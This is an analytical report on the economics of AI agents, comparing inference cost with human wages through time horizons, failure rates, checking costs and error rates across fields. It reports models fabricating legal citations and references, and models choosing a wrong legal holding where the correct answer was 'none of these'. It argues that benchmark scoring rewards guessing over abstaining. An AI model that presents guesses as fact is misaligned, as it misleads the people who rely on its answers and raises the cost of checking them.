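Whether providers sell at a loss depends on which costs one counts. The extra cost of one more answer is some chip time and a little electricity. The full cost also includes data centres that may stand half empty, the training of the model and the research behind it. A provider can therefore make a profit on each answer and still lose money overall. Tangermann (2026), in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*, writes that companies are taking a "massive hit" on tokens, largely because of the soaring cost of data centres. He also cites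 a Gartner calculation that, at a profit of 10 per cent per token, the industry would have to sell 50,000 to 100,000 times as many tokens by 2030 to justify its investments. Both points concern the full cost, so providers could still be making a healthy profit on each extra answer. Neither point shows whether prices would have to rise if investors lost patience.

There is also evidence of high margins. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell it at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. That assumes DeepSeek was making a profit, which Du does not show. Gundlach and colleagues provide broader evidence. They found that frontier prices for mathematics fell 11.7-fold a year with closed models included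 but only 4.7-fold among open-weight models, and they think this is partly because competition reduced the margins on closed models. Shrinking margins can lower prices only until the margins reach zero.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and the cost of renting AI chips moved in opposite directions over 2026, and EconoTimes reports that chip rents rose in November. Providers may have been getting more tokens out of each hour of chip time, customers may have been buying a cheaper mix of tokens, or providers may have been accepting thinner margins. Published prices are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and only the first two could continue for long.

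Gartner forecasts a more modest fall in providers' costs, expecting the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters to drop by more than 90 per cent between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.6-fold a year. The forecast is for a model of fixed size, whereas Gundlach and colleagues held performance fixed and so also counted the savings from smaller models that match the scores of larger ones. Gartner also expects that providers will not pass on all their savings, and that total spending on inference will rise because demand for tokens will grow faster than the cost per token falls.

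OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September that she wanted enterprise customers to pay only for completed work instead of by the token, according to Roytburg. Under such a contract, an agent that rereads its files for hours and then fails would cost the customer nothing, and OpenAI would have to pay for the computation.

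## AI and human work compared on cost

An employer choosing between an AI agent and a person has to compare the agent's cost per finished task, including failed attempts, with the person's wage for the same work. The *cost ratio* is the inference cost of completing a task divided by the cost of paying a human to complete it. If an agent uses $10 of tokens on a job that would take a programmer two hours at $100 an hour, the cost ratio is 5 per cent. Above 100 per cent, the programmer is cheaper. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so the ratio may be low for short jobs but not for long ones.

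### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group measures it, using over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

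A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in the comparison are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who knows the code well might need much less time. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

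*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. It found that the 50 per cent horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days. The 80 per cent horizon grew at about the same rate but was four to six times shorter, so a model that could do a two-hour task half the time could do only 20- to 30-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time.

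### The cost of a success

Suppose an agent attempts a task repeatedly until it succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability of success, and failures do not affect later attempts, the average number of attempts is 1 divided by that probability. So

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

If an attempt costs $20 and works half the time, each success costs $40 on average. Erol and colleagues called this figure the "cost-of-pass" in 2025, according to METR's review of ways to measure agents. The formula assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing, which is realistic when a computer can test the result but much less realistic otherwise.

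To apply it to tasks of different lengths, one needs to know how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, found that METR's early data fitted a constant chance of failure for every minute that a human would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

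probability of success = 2^(−t/T)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the 50 per cent horizon. An AI completes a task as long as the horizon half the time, one twice as long a quarter of the time, and one four times as long about 6 per cent of the time. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail.

In a hypothetical comparison, an agent with a four-hour horizon uses $5 of tokens for every hour a person would need to do the same work, and the person earns $100 an hour.

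| Length of task | Cost per attempt | Probability of success | Cost per success | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $5 | 84% | $6 | $100 | 6% |
| 4 hours | $20 | 50% | $40 | $400 | 10% |
| 8 hours | $40 | 25% | $160 | $800 | 20% |
| 16 hours | $80 | 6.3% | $1,280 | $1,600 | 80% |
| 24 hours | $120 | 1.6% | $7,680 | $2,400 | 320% |
| 40 hours | $200 | 0.1% | $204,800 | $4,000 | 5,120% |

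Retries stop paying where the cost per success equals the human cost. If the agent costs *a* per human-hour and the person earns *w*, this happens at

t = T × log₂(w/a)

In the example, w/a is 20 and the limit is 17.3 hours. The same limit applies to the choice of whether to try the agent once before giving the job to a person. One attempt at the eight-hour task costs $40 and has a 25 per cent chance of saving $800, so it saves $200 on average before subtracting the $40.

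Each halving of the agent's price raises the limit by one horizon, or four hours here. A tenfold price cut raises it from 17.3 to 30.6 hours, but doubling the horizon to eight hours raises it to 34.6. Under this model, reliability matters more than token prices for long tasks. For short tasks, the agent is so cheap that neither matters much.

### Whether failures follow a half-life

The evidence for a strict half-life is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested several models in 10,664 attempts at tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the results best fit a curve in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, as a half-life implies. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failing.

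METR's figures suggest that success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than a half-life implies. A half-life would make the 80 per cent horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, but METR found it to be four to six times shorter. A curve that falls faster at first and more slowly later fits better. One such curve replaces t/T in the exponent with (t/T)^κ, where a κ below 1 means that failures become less frequent as the task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Hamilton's analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord himself concluded in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". With κ at 0.7, the agent in the example would succeed at 16-hour tasks 16 per cent of the time, and the limit for retries would rise from 17 to 32 hours.

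Zhao shows that such a curve has two possible explanations. Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, or each task may have its own constant failure rate, with some tasks much harder than others of the same length. In the second case, the easier tasks supply most of the successes at long durations, which flattens the average curve. These explanations cannot be distinguished using METR's success curves alone, however precisely METR measures them.

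If the second explanation is right, retrying helps little, because a task that is too hard for the agent will still be too hard on the tenth attempt. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian. In 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated attempts, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent.

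Suppose GPT-5's pattern holds exactly, and the agent solves tasks in the mixed third half the time. The first attempt at a random task then has a 50 per cent chance of success. After one failure, the task is probably from the third the agent never solves, so the second attempt has a 17 per cent chance. The third attempt has a 10 per cent chance, the fourth 5.6 per cent and the fifth 2.9 per cent. If an attempt costs $10 and a person would charge $200, an attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 5 per cent chance of success. The employer should therefore give up after four failures, rather than keep trying indefinitely as the simple formula implies.

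The half-life model also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with two open models on tasks whose steps a computer could check individually. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. Splitting a long job into short ones may therefore help because a failure wastes less work and each step may become easier, though someone still has to divide the job and fit the parts together.

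### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

If the tasks that the best agents can complete become three times longer each year, and the agents cost three times more to run, their cost per hour of equivalent human work stays the same. If their costs grow faster than task length, they become less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks. In December 2025, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this might be happening. Some of the most impressive results would then be demonstrations of what is possible at great expense.

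Ord started from a METR chart of the time horizon that each model reached at different levels of spending per task. Both axes were logarithmic, so points with the same cost per human-hour lay on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, he found the line for the lowest hourly cost it reached, and called the point where that line touched the model's curve the *sweet spot*. Up to that point, a 10 per cent increase in spending lengthened the horizon by more than 10 per cent, and beyond it, by less. At his *saturation point*, a further 10 per cent of spending lengthened the horizon by only 1 per cent, a threshold that Ord admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

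He put the human cost at $120 an hour and read these figures from the chart:

| Agent | Cost per human-hour at a cheap point | Cost per human-hour nearer its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, where its final plateau began |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

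At its limit, o3 cost nearly three times as much as a person and failed half the time. Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and inferred that practical use would fall further behind METR's trend over time.

He acknowledged that the chart covered only a few models and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated a trend. He also warned against relying on the exact figures for OpenAI's newer models, because METR had estimated their costs from the prices of o1, an especially expensive model.

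### The case against rising costs

A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests testing directly whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. A 2026 reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong reports a similar test using METR's records of individual attempts. It estimates the price of each attempt from the number of tokens and compares it with the human cost of the same task.

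For each model, the analysis covered successful attempts at tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50 per cent horizon. The typical cost ratio for current leading models was about 3 per cent, and it had not risen from one generation to the next. Among the successful attempts, longer tasks did not have higher ratios than shorter ones. Spending per task had risen, but mainly because the tasks were bigger.

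The author also calculated the length of the longest task that an agent had at least a 50 per cent chance of completing within a cost limit. Without a limit, this length had doubled roughly every three months since 2024. With limits from a quarter down to one thirty-second of the human cost, the doubling time stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months. The tightest limit allows about $3 of tokens for every $100 of human work.

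The reply attributes Ord's much higher figures to his dividing a budget by a task length that doesn't match it. The budget on METR's chart is the most that an agent may spend on any one task. A model's 50 per cent horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so successes on very long tasks raise it. GPT-5 needed a budget big enough for four-hour tasks to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours, but Ord's method divides that budget by 1.6 hours, which alone inflates the result by a factor of 2.5. The budget must also cover the most expensive successes that count towards the horizon, which cost far more than a typical success. GPT-5's median cost for completing a task of one to two hours was $1.29, but Ord's method uses the budget needed to reach a horizon in that range, which was over $10. The author estimated that, across models, the method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to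 64.

The reply's author acknowledges that its figures are biased in the other direction. Agents probably succeed most often on tasks that are cheap for them, so the 3 per cent may describe an easy subset. When the author included failed attempts, the ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models. The ratios were also well below 100 per cent at the 80 per cent horizon, where models complete most tasks and the selection is weaker. The author also had to estimate prices, assuming that each attempt used about as many input as output tokens.

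Failures would have to be extremely expensive to reverse the conclusion. If successes and failures cost different amounts, then

cost per success = cost of a successful attempt + cost of a failed attempt × (1 − p)/p

where *p* is the probability of success. At the 50 per cent horizon, each success comes with one failure on average. If both cost 3 per cent of the human price, the total is 6 per cent. Even if failures cost ten times as much as successes, it is 33 per cent.

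Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, drew the same distinction in more general terms. If a model spends twice as much on a task that takes a person twice as long, its cost relative to the person's stays the same, so this kind of growth can continue without making AI uneconomical. Spending a larger share of the human cost on the same task can continue only until the agent costs as much as the person. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, though he illustrated it with invented data. He thought that some advances, such as reaching a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, depended on spending much more relative to human cost.

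Ord replied that the hourly cost at models' sweet spots and saturation points could still rise. But Greenblatt pointed out that METR had made its curves by cutting agents off early. An agent working to a large budget may leave an essential step until late, so it looks useless when cut off at any smaller budget. Ord accepted that the curves therefore do not show the best result achievable at each budget.

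Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release. Because the price of a given capability falls quickly, a task that is too expensive to run on a new model may be affordable on a smaller one a year or two later.

The data support the reply on the central question. The reply uses the costs of actual attempts at tasks of known length, and it covers more and newer models. For well-defined software tasks near a model's horizon, inference already cost a small fraction of a human wage, and that fraction had not been growing. Ord's warning still applies at the very limit of a model's ability, where a long series of expensive failures can cost more than paying a person. Neither analysis covers work that a computer cannot score.

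### When people overtake agents

A time horizon counts each task as either done or not done. In research and engineering, the result is often a matter of degree, such as how much faster a program runs, and more money buys a better result. In July 2026 METR proposed the *expenditure horizon* for such work. It is the budget above which humans achieve more than an agent given the same money. Agents tend to do better at small budgets because they find easy improvements quickly, but they run out of ideas sooner than humans do.

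METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Further gains were hard to find because so many people had already worked on the problem.

METR first estimated how much human labour those gains took. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements with a combined gain of 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record, and raised the model's estimates by 58 per cent because they were too low for those six improvements. Together, the two sources suggested about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

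METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the record of March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days on tokens and experiments. Timings vary by chance, so when a solution appeared to set a new best, METR re-ran it at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the re-runs, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

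Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4 per cent gain. The contest's maintainer judged roughly 70 per cent of these two models' ideas good enough to adopt, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes were too closely fitted to the exact target to be useful elsewhere.

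The experiments accounted for around 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR attributed the high share to its set-up, which gave the agents constant access to 32 chips and probably encouraged waste. METR did not expect a more efficient set-up to change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress had largely levelled off.

The horizons are much more sensitive to the estimate of human cost:

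| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost could easily be higher than $2,500. One contributor estimated that he spent another 500 hours or so over the year thinking and talking about general ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the average of 23 hours that the two contributors reported for specific improvements. METR also left out the human contestants' spending on chips, which was modest.

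Other problems could bias the result in either direction. The developers may have trained their models on this contest, which would improve the agents' results, and earlier agents had already found some of the easy gains, which would worsen them. METR also tested agents working alone, though a person working with an agent might do better than either. The figures describe models from mid-2026, before GPT-6. METR notes that if later agents outperform people at every budget, the expenditure horizon no longer has a finite value, and a plain ratio of costs is more useful.

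### Physics calculations for under $3

By autumn 2026, agents could do some expert work for a very small fraction of what it would cost to have humans do it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas of theoretical physics ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while physicists from neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. The agents could search the web and run their own programs but got no hints.

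GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. The whole test cost $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. Dividing each agent's total bill by its number of correct answers gives the cost per success:

| Agent's model | Correct answers out of 50 | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
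|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116.28 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240.43 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95.01 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37.42 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 (at list prices) | 21 | $311.71 | $14.84 |

If an expert needs eight hours and earns only $50 an hour, the human cost is $400 and Astra's cost ratio is 0.6 per cent. Each agent took the test only once, so small differences between their scores mean little. But no plausible error would bring Astra's ratio near 100 per cent.

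These were well-defined calculations whose answers a computer could check against a key. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to new cases, and they think physicists still have to choose the problems. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests larger assignments covering physics research from start to finish, the same model cost an average of $26.91 per attempt at its highest effort setting, over eleven times as much as in TheoPhysEval. Half the attempts cost $15.24 or less, but the most expensive 5 per cent cost over $90 each.

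DeepSeek's correct answers were the cheapest in TheoPhysEval, but the model failed on 23 of the 50 problems. A physicist without the answer key would have to work out which answers to trust. At $100 an hour, checking one answer for ten minutes costs $17, about twelve times the cost of a correct answer from DeepSeek.

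## Errors in different fields and the cost of checking

Most people who use AI have no answer key, so they must either check its output or accept the risk that it is wrong. The *checking cost* is the money and time needed to find out whether an output is correct.

### Why models state falsehoods

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors to two stages of training.

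In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn to spell words it has rarely seen, because spelling follows patterns. But it can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen, because there is no pattern to infer it from. It has still learned that sentences about birthdays contain dates, so it produces a plausible one.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound by comparing writing with a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. The model's verdict is "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

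err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of test statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often they occur. A well-calibrated model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements in the test. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the test.

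For birthdays, |V|/|E| is only 1/364, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The first stage of training also pushes δ towards zero. A model that gets 10 per cent of the test wrong will therefore generate false birthdays at least about 20 per cent of the time.

A related result connects errors to rare facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after the first stage. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much was missing from the sample.

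Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers could use the second stage of training, which rewards good answers, to teach a model to do something similar. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

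They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence *q* then expects to score

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure would lose a point on average by answering. The bound on the first stage is a proof. The explanation for the second stage is an argument about incentives, which Kalai and colleagues support with their review of scoring rules rather than an experiment.

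### Several error rates for one system

Many legal tools search a set of documents and give the relevant passages to a model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight such systems on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. They split every answer into separate factual claims and compared each with a reference.

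When a system that combined GPT-5 with keyword search answered questions on data protection law, 1.5 per cent of its claims were unsupported or contradicted. Because the average answer made about 18 claims, 20.1 per cent of answers contained at least one such claim. If these errors occurred independently, about 24 per cent of answers would contain one, close to the measured figure. Counting only claims that the reference contradicted, the rates fall to 0.9 per cent of claims and 10.7 per cent of answers. Someone who intends to rely on a whole answer needs one of the two per-answer rates.

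Averages also combine easy and hard material. Models answering the Japanese bar exam hallucinated 66.9 per cent of the precedents they mentioned, compared with 14.8 per cent of the statutes, according to *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). A simple rate does not reflect how serious the errors are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that it gives a made-up citation the same weight as a made-up treatment protocol.

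### Law and medicine

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations, counting one as false if the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a different case. The share of false citations fell from around 25 per cent for early versions of GPT-3.5 to 1.23 per cent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to check.

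Searching a legal database usually shows whether a case exists, though commercial providers charge up to $100 per query and free databases have gaps. Checking whether a real case supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to read the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases the simplest failure, "not the whole problem". By October 2026 a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

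Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, which cites the tracker, tested whether models notice when the right authority is missing. Each question showed a passage from an American judgment and asked which of several holdings, or rulings on a point of law, the court had attributed to a cited case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that the right answer was "none of these". The models often picked a holding anyway:

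| Model | Picked a holding when none was correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% |

This is what one would expect if training rewards guessing. But the models tested were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so leading models might do much better.

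When AI systems give medical advice, their most common serious error is to leave something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources. The test used 100 real cases in which a general physician had asked a specialist for advice. Panels of specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and the study used these ratings to score each system's recommendations. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test.

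Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher share than for following the advice of any of the systems. The scoring was also strict, often counting an action as omitted if the model had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have added without being told.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions and still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. People checking AI output can therefore introduce errors as well as remove them.

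A comparison of hospital records also found that omissions were the main weakness of AI. For patients with acute poisoning, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward* reported an average of 2.31 errors per record for GPT-5.1, 2.56 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 1.38 for physicians. The models omitted about twice as much as the physicians but did not fabricate significantly more. Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications because they leave no suspicious statement for a reader to look up.

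### References, software and mathematics

Fabricated references are still rare in published scientific papers, but they are spreading quickly. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. The audit could not prove that AI had produced each one, since fraudulent publishers also invent references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large online archives would gain about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

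Rates of false references are much higher in unedited AI output. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only 40 to 50 per cent of the references GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers existed. Rates in published papers are lower partly because people still supply most references and partly because some authors remove the false ones.

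Measurements of these errors can also be wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of the references in a set of survey papers were fabricated. When its author checked the papers' source files, the figure fell to about 0.14 per cent. Most of the apparent fabrications were errors in how the software had extracted and classified the references.

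Software has no comparable general error rate. Programmers can run automatic tests in seconds, but these cover only the behaviour someone thought to test. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes agents proposed to reorganise existing programs. Developers accepted 73.5 per cent of them. Many of the accepted changes triggered new warnings from code-quality scanners, often while fixing old problems, and developers accepted some with security warnings without any visible discussion. Human code has flaws too. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites several studies that often found vulnerabilities in AI-written code, and one that found it no more vulnerable than human code.

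Formal mathematics has the most dependable check. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. According to an entry in the references of *ProofVMM* (2026), the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to check by hand. The kernel can check them with little computation, and the result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof.

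People still have to check that the formal theorem says what they meant. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes a case in which an AI-written paper assumed four additional derivatives while the matching Lean result used five. The Lean proof was valid, but it proved a slightly different statement. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise economics papers, found that mistakes in matching statements were its most common problem. This check takes far less work than reading a proof of millions of lines, because people only have to read the theorem and its definitions.

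Many AI proofs have no such certificate. About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's public collection had Lean versions when *Studying proof data with proof theory* appeared. For the others, readers must rely on experts, who can be mistaken. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof that seemed likely to be correct until specialists criticised it.

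The error rates below measure different things, so they are not comparable across fields. The other columns show why the same error rate would matter more in some fields than in others.

| Field | One measured rate | Finding an error | Harm if nobody finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 6.57% of citations false (GPT-5.1) | A search for invented cases, close reading for misused ones | Lost cases, court sanctions |
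| Medicine | Potential severe harm in 2.9–24.6% of cases | Expert judgement, especially for omissions | Injury or death |
| Scientific references | One biomedical paper in 277 has a fabricated one | A database search, with many false alarms | Wasted effort, misplaced trust |
| Software | No general rate | Automatic tests, then human review | Anything from a minor fault to a data breach |
| Formal mathematics | No invalid steps in a proof the kernel accepts | Automatic for the proof, human for the theorem's wording | Confusion over what someone has proved |

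### Accuracy and reliability

A user can know an agent's correct average success rate on exactly the kind of work they need done and still not know which answers to check. Suppose two agents each succeed 60 per cent of the time. One always completes the same 60 per cent of tasks and fails the rest, while the other has a 60 per cent chance on every task. An employer can give the first agent only the work it does well, but any result from the second might be wrong.

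Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate this property from accuracy. Their paper, which Narayanan co-wrote, first appeared in February 2026, and a later version covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can be disastrous, they divide reliability into four parts:

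- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. They ran every task five times.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, changes the format of the data or makes its tools fail.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules, such as by issuing an incorrect refund, and how much damage this does.

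The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task. An agent that always completes the same tasks and always fails the others scores 1, because *p* is 1 or 0 for every task. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success on every task scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they remained inconsistent, and on the general tasks some of the latest were worse than older models at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Most models handled tool failures well, but many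 performed worse when someone reworded a request.

Two benchmarks are limited evidence for a claim about agents in general, and the overall score depends on how one weights its parts. Consistency also looked different on METR's software tasks, where agents usually either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. Still, even at the same error rate, the cost of checking depends on how well an agent's confidence identifies its errors. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and each check costs $50, checking them all costs $5,000. If the agent's 20 least certain answers reliably included all ten errors, checking only those would cost $1,000.

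### The cost of an accepted result

The full cost of an AI result includes the attempt, the check and the damage from errors that the check misses. Let

- *c* be the cost of an attempt and *v* the cost of checking it,
- *p* be the chance that the attempt is right,
- *d* be the share of errors that the check catches, and
- *L* be the loss from accepting a wrong result.

Assume that correct results always pass the check, and that the user tries again after a rejection with the same chance of success. The probability that an attempt passes is

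a = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)

The first term covers correct results and the second covers errors that slip through. On average it takes 1/a attempts to get one accepted result, so

cost per accepted result = (c + v)/a + L(1 − p)(1 − d)/a

As an invented example, suppose a model drafts a document for $1 and is right 90 per cent of the time. A professional checks the draft for $50 and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each missed error costs $10,000. Then *a* is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The attempts and checks cost $51/0.92, or about $55, and the missed errors cost $10,000 × 0.02/0.92, or about $217. The total is about $273, and it would still be about $272 if the model were free.

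Now suppose the output is a formal proof, also right 90 per cent of the time, and a proof checker checks each one for $0.10 and catches every error. Then *a* is 0.9, and each accepted proof costs $1.10/0.9, or about $1.22. The two models cost the same and are equally accurate, but an accepted result costs more than 220 times as much in the first case. The proof figure assumes that someone has already confirmed that the theorem is the intended one.

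AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, and has had less effect on professions where a person must judge each result, partly because mathematical results can be checked cheaply and completely. In experimental science, checking a result may require a laboratory test that costs far more than $50.

### Better models

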